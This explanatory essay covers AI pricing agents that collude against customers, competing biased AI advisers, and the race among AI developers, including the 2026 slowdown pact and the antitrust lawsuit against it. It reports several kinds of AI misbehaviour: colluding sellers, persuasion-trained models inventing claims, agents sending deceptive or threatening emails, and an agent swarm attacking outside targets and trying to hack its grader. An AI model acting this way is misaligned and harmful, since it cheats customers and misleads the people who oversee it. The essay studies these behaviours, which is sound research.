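These experiments mostly pitted a program against a copy of itself. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether collusion survives when the sellers differ. It used DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and made agents patient or short-sighted by telling them how far ahead to look when maximising profit. The table gives results from the January 2026 version of the paper.

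| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

A short-sighted seller has more reason to undercut, and one that cannot see its rival's past prices has trouble detecting undercutting. The high figure for three sellers is more surprising. This may be partly because extra sellers lower the competitive price, which leaves more room to raise prices. In Calvano's market, the monopoly price is 31 per cent above the competitive price with two sellers and 54 per cent above it with four. Three sellers also took longer to settle on a price than two, and five never sustained collusion during the experiment.

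Keppo and colleagues also found that pairing a language model with a Q-learning program prevented lasting collusion, but pairing a larger language model with a smaller one did not. In the second pair, the larger model led and the smaller one followed. The researchers suggest that competition authorities should encourage firms to use different kinds of algorithms.

Lee's results make this advice look less reliable. Lee put four sellers in each market, using inexpensive models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. When all four sellers were copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, they captured 79 per cent of the extra profit available from collusion. Four copies of Google's model captured 72 per cent, and four of DeepSeek's captured 24 per cent. Among mixed markets, only those with one seller from each company were significantly less collusive than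 the average market of identical models.

In the mixed markets, the models that did the most to raise prices benefited the least. Google's model opened with the highest price and usually stayed high, while the others charged a few cents less and took its customers. Google's model responded to only about one in five new undercuts. DeepSeek's model earned the largest share of the extra profit. A law that punished whichever seller raised the price first would therefore miss the seller that gained the most.

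Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, show that even the choice of model and instructions does not determine the outcome. In one arrangement, similar to that of Fish and colleagues, the model chose a price every round after seeing the full history of both sellers' prices. In the other, it saw a summary of its own past profits and, only every 25 or 50 rounds, set a probability for each possible price. Software then drew the actual prices from those probabilities.

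Agents in the first arrangement kept prices high even when the goods were identical, a setting in which most ordinary learning programs eventually compete the price down to near cost. With the full price history, an agent can see that its rival is holding a high price and do the same. Agents in the second arrangement moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other, because a failed attempt to charge more looks like evidence that high prices are unprofitable when an agent has a summary of profits. The second arrangement also costs less to run because it calls the model far less often, so some firms may choose it for reasons unrelated to competition.

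Prices followed a different pattern when an agent that could see its rival's prices competed with one that could not. The first agent could set a high price, and the second learned to charge slightly less and take the customers. The first sometimes cut its price briefly to win some back, then raised it again. Prices never settled, but both sellers' prices could stay above cost.

### Who is left out

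An agent that remembers past moves, expects others to respond to its own and forgives lapses can help save a shared lake. The same abilities help sellers keep charging the monopoly price at their customers' expense. If an experiment measured only the sellers' payoffs, their collusion would look like a success for cooperative AI.

Making agents less cooperative does not reliably protect the people left out of their cooperation. GPT-5 Nano was the least cooperative model in Affonso's comparison. In Lee's markets, four copies of it captured none of the extra profit from collusion, but their prices still drifted above the monopoly level. At those prices, sellers lose so many customers that they earn less than they would at the monopoly price, and the remaining customers pay more.

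Dafoe and colleagues suggested that cooperative skill has to be widely shared to do more good than harm. If so, buyers need capable agents too. When a buyer's agent compares every offer, a small price cut attracts more customers, so sellers gain more from undercutting each other. But *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a study in which platforms and sellers each learned to exploit the biases of language-model shopping agents, and harmed consumers without any agreement between them.

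### Testing remedies

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared three ways to lower the prices. It repeated Fish and colleagues' experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, which colluded less than GPT-4. Without any remedy, prices ended above the competitive level in 76 per cent of runs with the profit-focused instructions and 29 per cent of runs with the other instructions.

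A warning in the prompt reduced prices but did not remove the problem. Charging sellers expected damages reduced prices further, to near the competitive level. The damages grew with the overcharge, an idea Garra took from a model by the economist Joseph Harrington. In that model, a fixed fine does not change the price a cartel eventually charges, because its members pay the same fine however much they overcharge. Damages that rise with the price give them a reason to lower it.

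The strongest remedy, a third seller that entered the market at random times, pushed prices below the competitive level for a market with such an entrant. Customers gain from this in the short run, but a real firm would not keep entering if prices were too low to cover its costs. The damages scheme would also be hard to apply in practice, because a court has to estimate the competitive price from incomplete data, whereas a researcher can calculate it exactly.

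*Institutional AI* also suggests that warnings are not enough to prevent collusion. In its experiment, two sellers chose quantities instead of prices. According to Lee's summary, outside enforcement reduced collusion, but a prohibition in the prompt alone did not.

### What the law forbids

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on prices, but it allows a firm to keep its price high because it expects others to do the same. Clark and Ershov write that in most countries a firm that adopts pricing software on its own breaks no competition law, even if prices rise as a result. Courts look for communication between competitors, partly because high prices can have innocent causes such as rising costs.

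Algorithmic pricing is easier to challenge in court when competitors use the same software company. RealPage, based in Texas, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice and eight states sued the company, alleging that competing landlords gave it private information about their rents and leases, which it used to recommend prices to all of them. Lawyers call this a *hub-and-spoke* arrangement, because the competitors coordinate through a central company instead of contacting each other. In November 2025 RealPage agreed to settle without admitting wrongdoing. Under the settlement, its software would no longer use competitors' private data when recommending a rent, and any such data used to train its models would have to be at least 12 months old.

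State legislatures have gone further. In October 2025 New York banned landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates prices using data from several owners. A California law that took effect in January 2026 also covers other industries. It prohibits using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also prohibits pressing others to adopt the prices such an algorithm recommends. Jamie Court, president of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, said that letting an algorithm fix petrol prices is "no better" than station owners meeting to do it. The California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the law as too broad, arguing that many businesses use pricing software without inflating prices.

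These measures would not apply to the sellers in Calvano's or Fish's experiments, which shared no private data and made no agreement. Keppo and colleagues see their finding about unequal data as support for the government's theory in the RealPage case. That support is limited because they varied access to a competitor's past prices. Those prices are public in many markets, such as German petrol, and a rule against sharing private data would leave them available.

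Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could instead examine the algorithms, ban pricing rules that make collusion likely and test programs in simulated markets before firms use them. This is harder with language models, whose pricing rules aren't written in readable code. A ban on retaliation would also miss the equilibria that don't rely on threats. Bichler and colleagues found that the same model can collude or compete, so a test would have to cover a firm's whole system, including the data it receives and how often it changes prices.

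The law could also make firms responsible for software they cannot explain. In 2018 the Monopolies Commission, which advises the German government, proposed that if evidence of algorithmic collusion grew, firms accused of illegal conduct might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to it. Daniel Glad, an official at the US Department of Justice, took a similar position in a 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote: "'The model did it' is not compliance." A small shop that bought an ordinary pricing assistant would struggle to prove this, because asking the assistant whether it colludes is not a reliable test.

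## AI models competing for users and audiences

AI companies also compete over what their models tell people. Unlike colluding sellers, who all want the customer to pay more, these companies can have conflicting interests. For example, a drug company loses when a doctor prescribes a competitor's drug. Research is mixed on whether this kind of competition helps the listener. One proof shows that several companies, each with its own bias, can serve a user as well as an unbiased one would. In one experiment, however, models trained to win over an audience usually made more false or inflammatory claims.

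### Biases that cancel

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) gives the proof. In its main example, a doctor asks AI assistants how to treat patients. Other things being equal, each assistant favours better treatments, but it also favours drugs from the company that built or sponsors it.

Suppose companies A and B each make one drug and one assistant. The right drug is worth 10 to a patient and the wrong one 6, and 60 per cent of patients need drug A. The doctor cares only about the patients. Each company cares about them too, but gains 3 when the doctor prescribes its drug and loses 3 when she prescribes the other.

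| | Doctor | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient needs A, gets A | 10 | 13 | 7 |
| Patient needs A, gets B | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Patient needs B, gets B | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| Patient needs B, gets A | 6 | 9 | 3 |

Company A wants every patient to get its drug, including those who need B. If it had the only assistant, it would reveal nothing useful, and the doctor would prescribe A to everyone because most patients need it. She would then average 8.4 and company A 11.4. With honest advice, she would average 10 and company A 10.6.

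This outcome is not stable once company B has an assistant too. B averages 5.4 when every patient gets drug A, but 9.4 if its assistant tells the truth. So B offers honest advice and the doctor gets 10, even though neither company's interests match hers.

In every row of the table, the average of the two companies' utilities equals the doctor's, and this is the condition that Collina and colleagues generalise. Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the user's utility when she takes action *a* and the facts are *y*, and let *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) be provider *i*'s. There must be weights *w*ᵢ that are not negative and add up to 1, a constant *c* and a small error ε such that, for every *a* and *y*,

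|Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε.

In words, the user's utility is close to a weighted average of the providers' utilities, apart from a constant. Mathematicians call the set of all such averages the *convex hull*. In the example, both weights are one half, and *c* and ε are zero. The weights have to exist, but nobody has to know them.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose ε is zero and, in some equilibrium, the user does worse than she would with a perfectly aligned assistant. Any provider could switch to offering that assistant, which would raise the user's utility and therefore the weighted average of the providers' utilities. At least one provider would then gain by switching, so this cannot be an equilibrium. If ε is above zero, the user can lose up to 2ε, because the average can be off by up to ε both before and after the switch.

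### What the user has to do

The proof works only if the switch has the same result whichever provider makes it. Collina and colleagues ensure this in three ways, each requiring something different of the user. In all three theorems, the providers fix their models in advance, and the guarantee holds in every Nash equilibrium among them.

In one theorem, the user consults every assistant and makes the best possible use of their answers. The theorem assumes that a perfectly aligned assistant could teach her which action is best. She would then take that action no matter who taught her, and her outcome is at most 2ε worse than the one the aligned assistant would give her.

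Another theorem describes a less calculating user. In each round of conversation she honestly reports how good she expects each action to be. At the end she chooses an action with a probability proportional to e^(λ × expected utility), so she usually picks a good one but sometimes makes mistakes, less often when λ is larger. The theorem also assumes that her information and the assistants' are substitutes, so that each is worth less to her once she has the other. Her shortfall is then 2ε, plus at most 1/λ times the logarithm of the number of actions, plus an error that shrinks as the conversation gets longer. The guarantee on this error is very weak. With two actions, utilities between 0 and 1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the formula requires about 120 trillion rounds to ensure that her estimates are within 0.1 of the truth, though real conversations may need far fewer.

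In the third theorem, which is the most practical, the user tests every assistant and then uses only the one that serves her best on average, as a hospital might sign a contract with one supplier after a trial period. She again gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned assistant would give her. The theorem requires no assumption about what each party knows, but she must correctly measure how well each assistant serves her.

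All this builds on *Bayesian persuasion*, a theory Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. An informed sender commits to a rule for what to reveal, and a receiver who knows the rule draws the right conclusions. Collina and colleagues use a courtroom version to show that consulting several biased advisers is not enough. Two thirds of defendants are guilty, and a judge gets a utility of 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor likes convictions and the defence lawyer likes acquittals, but among the verdicts they like, both prefer correct ones to wrong ones. Their utilities add up to the judge's.

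Now suppose each lawyer plans as if the judge will hear nobody else. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge without information would convict everyone. The defence lawyer declares all the innocent defendants innocent, and half the guilty ones too. A defendant declared innocent is then as likely to be guilty as not, and the judge acquits when the odds are even. The judge hears both lawyers and still gets a third of the verdicts wrong. A prosecutor who took the defence's strategy into account would gain by exposing the guilty. The benefit of competition therefore comes from providers responding to each other, and a user may not get it just by asking several chatbots.

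### Whether real models meet the condition

To test the condition, Collina and colleagues checked whether a weighted average of models fits a user better than the best single model. For the ETHICS dataset, they used GPT-4.1-mini's ratings of 1,000 moral scenarios as the user's utility, with the model prompted to answer as an ordinary person who relies on common sense. The same model then rated the scenarios again under 100 rewordings of the instructions, each representing a different provider. The best weighted average had about 52 per cent less squared error than the best single provider.

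For MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, the user's utility was the average rating people gave each film, and the error fell by about 71 per cent. The researchers also used OpinionQA, which contains answers to opinion surveys from Americans and nine language models. They sampled 50 people from each survey, and weighted combinations of the models again matched these people better than the best single model did.

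These results are encouraging but do not show that the condition holds. In the ETHICS test, one model played both the user and all the providers. All three tests measured average error, whereas the theorems require a limit on the error for every action in every state of the world.

The MovieLens test also casts doubt on one reason for expecting the condition to hold. If developers all try to match what users want and their errors are random, a simple average of their models should come close to what users want. On MovieLens, the simple average did worse than the best single model, so the models' errors were not random around people's ratings. Even if the errors were independent, it would take many models to cancel them out. With 10 actions and 100 possible states, the paper's formula requires 530 models to be 95 per cent sure of an error no larger than 0.1. Only a few companies build leading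 models, and they train them on much of the same text.

Collina and colleagues also simulated competition in three small markets with up to six providers. Even in the worst equilibrium, the user never did worse than the theorem predicted, and adding a second provider usually helped her considerably. But competition does not always help when the condition fails, according to the 2026 conference abstract of *Emergent Alignment via Competition*.

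### Many users who want different things

A doctor, a patient and an insurer may want different things from the same assistant. An extension by Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, finds that competition's ability to serve them all depends on whether companies can give each user a different model.

In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, two companies serve two users who want to learn the same fact. Company 1 gains 1 if user 1 learns it and 3 if user 2 does not. Company 2 gains 1 if user 2 learns it and 3 if user 1 does not. If each company must offer everyone the same model, telling one user means telling both. Each company gets 3 if both users stay ignorant and 1 if both learn the fact, so neither company reveals it.

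With personalised models, company 1 can inform user 1 alone. If it does, it gets 4 and company 2 gets 0. Company 2 is tempted to do the same, so both inform their favoured user and each gets 1 instead of 3. This is the same prisoner's dilemma the lamp makers faced, and both users learn the fact because the companies cannot keep silent.

The general result requires each company's utility to be roughly a weighted sum of separate parts, one for each user, plus a constant: *U*ⱼ ≈ Σᵢ *λ*ⱼᵢ*F*ⱼᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *y*) + *c*ⱼ. *F*ⱼᵢ measures how much company *j* likes what user *i* does, and *λ*ⱼᵢ measures how much it cares about that user. Each user's own utility must also be close to a weighted sum of the parts that concern that user, *u*ᵢ ≈ Σⱼ *w*ⱼᵢ*F*ⱼᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *y*) + *c*ᵢ. If both conditions hold, personalised models serve every user almost as well as a perfectly aligned assistant with the information the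 companies have in common.

This guarantee still holds when a new user with unusual preferences arrives. When everyone gets the same model, a newcomer's arrival can leave existing users worse off. In one example, an existing user's utility falls from 1 to two thirds because the only provider now prefers to keep the newcomer uninformed. Shared models can still serve everyone under a stricter condition: each company's own utility must be close to a weighted sum of the users' utilities, and a company must be able to reveal everything it knows.

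Language models match some groups' opinions better than others'. Using OpinionQA, Collina and colleagues treated groups of Americans as users and language models as companies. Among political groups, the models' answers matched very conservative respondents least well. For most ways of dividing the population, the worst-served groups had errors 5 to 20 per cent above the average, so competition among these models would guarantee those groups less.

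### Models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what happens when developers train models to win over audiences. The title alludes to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about contests in which every competitor sacrifices something valuable to keep up with the others. El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with about 8 billion parameters each. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from the biographies of candidates for Congress, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

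GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 characters, who compared two texts based on the same source and chose the one they preferred. Training then made the model writing the texts more likely to produce the kind the majority chose. In a version called *text feedback*, that model also learned to predict the characters' comments. GPT-4o then checked texts based on 1,024 new sources for each task. The table shows the percentage it flagged before and after training with text feedback.

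| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist language in speeches | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in speeches | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouraging unsafe acts in posts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

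After training, Qwen's posts beat those of the untrained model in 57.5 per cent of comparisons, and disinformation in them rose by 188.6 per cent, from a low base of about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Disinformation in Llama's posts fell by 28.9 per cent, even though the posts also became more popular. The other eight comparisons in the table all show increases, most of them small.

The paper's abstract overstates how closely success and harm are linked. It pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different ways of training Llama. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Training with text feedback barely improved Qwen's sales pitches, which won 50.5 per cent of comparisons, but misrepresentation in them rose.

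The measures are also crude. GPT-4o counted a text as disinformation if it contained any number not in the source. One flagged post said that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. This rule could miss an invented quotation and flag a correct sum of two figures from the source. GPT-4o agreed with human labels on 18 of 20 examples for most of the problems and on 16 of 20 for encouraging unsafe acts.

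The choice of audience also affected the results. The original characters included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou replaced them with profiles listing age, sex, education, income and place of residence, the trained models won slightly more often than before. Populist language still rose by an average of 19 per cent and misrepresentation by 18 per cent, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

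People found the trained Llama model's sales pitches more persuasive than the untrained version's. In a test with 38 raters and 49 products, they preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent, which was close to its result with simulated customers. El and Zou's significance test treated the 925 choices as independent, although each rater made about 25 of them, so it somewhat overstates the certainty of the result. The raters also could not buy the products to find out whether the pitches were true.

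### Persuasion without a rival

Later work suggests that a reward for persuasion can cause the damage even without competition. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. Each model got a fixed list of evidence and had three turns to convince another model, playing a juror, that the defendant was guilty, with no defence lawyer to reply. The prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror's belief moved.

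When a juror started out 10 per cent convinced, the larger of the two main models raised that figure by 37 percentage points before training and by 86 after it. The number of invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The trained models also invented more claims when they advertised houses or gave nutrition advice, tasks they had not been trained for. Some of the invented claims were probably mistakes, because the models became worse at recognising their own false claims as training went on.

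Wei and colleagues found that honest methods, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief. The reward did not specifically favour lying, but it did not discourage it either. A rival with a reason to expose false claims might have discouraged it, and the competing providers play that role in Collina's theorem.

Competition does not always prevent dishonesty, though. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,583 emails between AI agents that ran competing vending machines for a simulated year. The agents used 13 leading models that the researchers had not trained for the task, and the agents' instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited deception. About one email in eight contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude, and false claims were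 the most common. Models that earned more were no more or less likely to send such emails.

An agent that had received a misleading or hostile email had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back. Low stock raised the odds by a similar amount. The study compared emails within a competitive market, so it cannot show how much of the deception was due to competition. The emails also went to other sellers, not customers, who would have different reasons to be suspicious.

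### Why the results differ

El and Zou's experiment does not contradict the theorem, because it does not meet several of the theorem's assumptions. Most importantly, Collina's user chooses the assistant that leads to the best results for her, while El and Zou's audience chose the text it liked best before seeing any results. Describing a phone case as silicone can attract buyers even if the description is false. A buyer can at least return the case, but a voter may never find out whether a speech was accurate. The theorem is therefore more plausible for advice that people can check against experience. Even then, people may judge badly, as in Anthropic's trading experiment, where they rated the weaker agent's deals as fair as the stronger agent's.

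The competing models in El and Zou's study also had no reason to correct each other. Both sales pitches described the same product, both speeches promoted the same candidate, and the customer had to buy something. In the drug example, company B told the truth because doing so won patients from company A. If two pitches for the same phone case both exaggerate, neither seller gains by pointing out the other's exaggeration.

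The same problem arises whenever all the providers share a bias. Suppose a cheap generic drug is worth 10 to some patients and either branded drug is worth 8 to them. If the doctor divides these patients equally between the two branded drugs, each company gets 11 half the time and 5 the other half, an average of 8. If she prescribes the generic, both companies lose a sale and each gets 7, so neither gains by mentioning it. In the theorem's terms, if every provider's utility is the user's utility plus the same bias, every weighted average of the providers' utilities contains that bias. Companies that all earn more when people spend longer with a chatbot would share a bias of this kind.

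Competition for users also does nothing for people who are not users. Suppose a lamp maker asks several assistants for the cheapest way to get rid of scrap. An assistant perfectly aligned with the lamp maker would suggest dumping it in the pit outside the town, and competition would ensure that the lamp maker hears about this option. The people who later drink from the polluted well have no say in which assistant wins. Collina's theorems leave them out by assumption, much as the first welfare theorem excludes externalities. Elections have the same problem even if every voter is satisfied with the speech they heard, because the winner also governs people who never heard it.

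Developers can make persuasive models more honest. Wei and colleagues got the best results by telling the model which methods were acceptable, training it on a few honest examples and penalising dishonest methods. Training the model only to detect invented claims did not reliably help. Wei and colleagues still found it difficult to reduce dishonesty without losing persuasive power, so a company that adopts such safeguards may lose customers to competitors that do not. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected El and Zou's election data but let them train a model to sell products and attract likes.

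## The race among AI developers

A company that spends three extra months testing a model gives its rivals three months to win over its customers. Each company may therefore test less than it would if the others also waited. But customers dislike models that misbehave, so the same rivalry could make companies more careful.

### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out the best-known model of the first effect in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, published in *AI & Society* in 2016). They assume that the first AI of a certain kind will transform the world, so only the winner of the race matters, and that building it carelessly can cause a disaster.

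Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to μ. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team's utility is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e* is the teams' *enmity*. If it is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more skill matters and the less often a weak team can overtake a strong one by skipping precautions.

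Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and its AI would then be more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = μ/(*en*). If this is more than 1, the teams choose total safety.

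With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, the race is a social dilemma. The equilibrium safety level is one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Each team's expected utility is 0.25, because it wins half the time and its AI works in half of those cases. If both teams chose total safety, each would get 0.5. But one team could then lower its safety to 0.7, win about 75 per cent of the time and get 0.53, leaving the other with about 0.25.

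### Rivals, information and enmity

The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

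Lower enmity makes the race safer in every version of the model. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous, but they can make it safer when teams know only their own capability. In that case weak teams take the big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. If μ is 5 and *e* is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

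Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When everyone knows everyone's capability, safety depends on the leader's advantage over the second team, Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake only by going below *s* − Δ. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team, so it gains by overtaking if *se* is greater than Δ. The leader therefore lowers its safety to Δ/*e*, just low enough to remove the second team's reason to overtake. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

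In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that real teams knew almost nothing about who was ahead, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish test scores with most new models, so they know much more about who is ahead.

The percentages depend on the model's assumptions that safety slows development and that a single winner takes everything, so they are not forecasts. The model also leaves out almost everyone a disaster would harm, because it assigns utilities only to the teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster is equally bad for every firm.

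*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. A simple case shows how this can happen. If a rival is going to release an equally dangerous system anyway, a company that waits suffers the same disaster and also loses the race, so the size of the disaster makes no difference to its choice. The size matters if waiting would make the disaster less likely, for example because the rival would also wait.

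*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is often a mistake even for a selfish competitor. It claims that people who favour racing, who treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, overestimate the prize and underestimate the danger to the winner. It also claims that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If this is right, some developers are in less of a dilemma than they think, and better information about the risks could lead them to slow down without an agreement.

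### Whether customers reward safety

The case for competition rests on customers wanting reliable models. A firm does not want a coding assistant that deletes its files or falsely reports that a test passed. Developers that prevent such behaviour should win customers, and the techniques they use overlap with those that would keep a more powerful system under control.

In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Rinehart (2026) argues that pressure to release new models has created strong incentives to build better alignment tools. His main example is Petri, an AI agent that holds realistic conversations with another model to try to provoke deception, sabotage and other bad behaviour. A separate model scores the results, which gives developers a number to improve. Misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025, and Rinehart credits Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with significant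 progress.

It is hard to say how much of this progress came from competition. Rinehart excludes xAI from his praise, although it competed in the same market. The scores also cannot show what the companies would have done with fewer rivals and more time. Rinehart himself says there is no guarantee the trend will continue as models become more capable.

A more basic difficulty is that customers pay for their own safety but have much less reason to pay for other people's. Suppose a test costs a developer 3 and would save its customers 4 by catching errors in their work. Customers will pay enough to make the test worthwhile. But if the test saves customers nothing and instead prevents 10 in damage to strangers, a developer that runs it has to raise its price or accept a lower profit, and a rival that skips it can charge less, as in the example of the lamp makers' polluted well. Making developers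 liable for the damage would help, but a court can't collect more than a company owns, and a catastrophe could cost far more than that.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a 2026 incident involving this kind of harm, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded their work. The incident is named after OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The economic damage was minimal. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

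Amodei has long hoped that companies will compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". But by September 2026 he had concluded that investing in safety was not enough and that companies also had to improve their models more slowly.

### When rivals can cooperate

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield treated safety as a collective action problem. They gave five conditions that make a company more likely to cooperate: it trusts the others to do so, it gains more when everyone cooperates, it loses less if it cooperates alone, it gains less by exploiting the others, and it expects a worse result if nobody cooperates.

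Trust alone is not enough if two AI companies face the lamp makers' payoffs, where each gets 2 if both take time to test and 1 if both rush. Testing is then not worthwhile for either company, even if it completely trusts the other to test.

Suppose customers or regulators penalise a company that rushes alone, so that it gets only 1.5 instead of 3. If *p* is the probability that the other company tests, the expected payoff is 2*p* from testing and 1.5*p* + (1 − *p*) from rushing. Testing is better when *p* is above two thirds. If both companies also realise that a race would leave them with 0.5 each instead of 1, the threshold falls to one half. If a company that tests alone can also earn 0.25 instead of nothing, the threshold falls to one third.

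With these changes the game has two stable outcomes, one where both companies test and one where both rush, and which one they reach can depend on trust. Askell and her co-authors recommended joint research on shared problems, more outside oversight and stronger incentives to meet safety standards. They also wanted to correct misconceptions about AI development, since a company that wrongly believes its rivals are racing may start to race.

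### The proposal to slow down

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the signatories asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

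Amodei published his essay on 12 September. His main reason for acting then was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and he feared this could outpace people's ability to control it. He thought one or two extra years before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time for safety research. He did not propose to stop training models.

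Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators lasting access, like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The evaluators help with Askell's first condition, because a company has more reason to trust another's promise when somebody is checking it.

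Rivals responded quickly. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed on the same day. Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026) reports that Altman also said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators.

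Amodei and Altman disagreed about the law. Amodei wanted the American government to mediate between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

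Before Amodei's essay, Felstead (2025) had warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action might deter companies from testing models together or sharing safety information, even when this would clearly do good. In May 2026 the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a think tank that generally opposes regulation, asked the antitrust agencies to create safe harbours for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. According to Gold (2026), some senators had tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill.

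The Trump administration was hostile to the idea. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. After companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, the administration accused them of "moat-digging", or protecting themselves from new competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

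### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would make subscriptions less valuable, and that this breaks section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade. They are suing on behalf of all paying subscribers, and want the court to stop the conduct and award three times the subscribers' losses.

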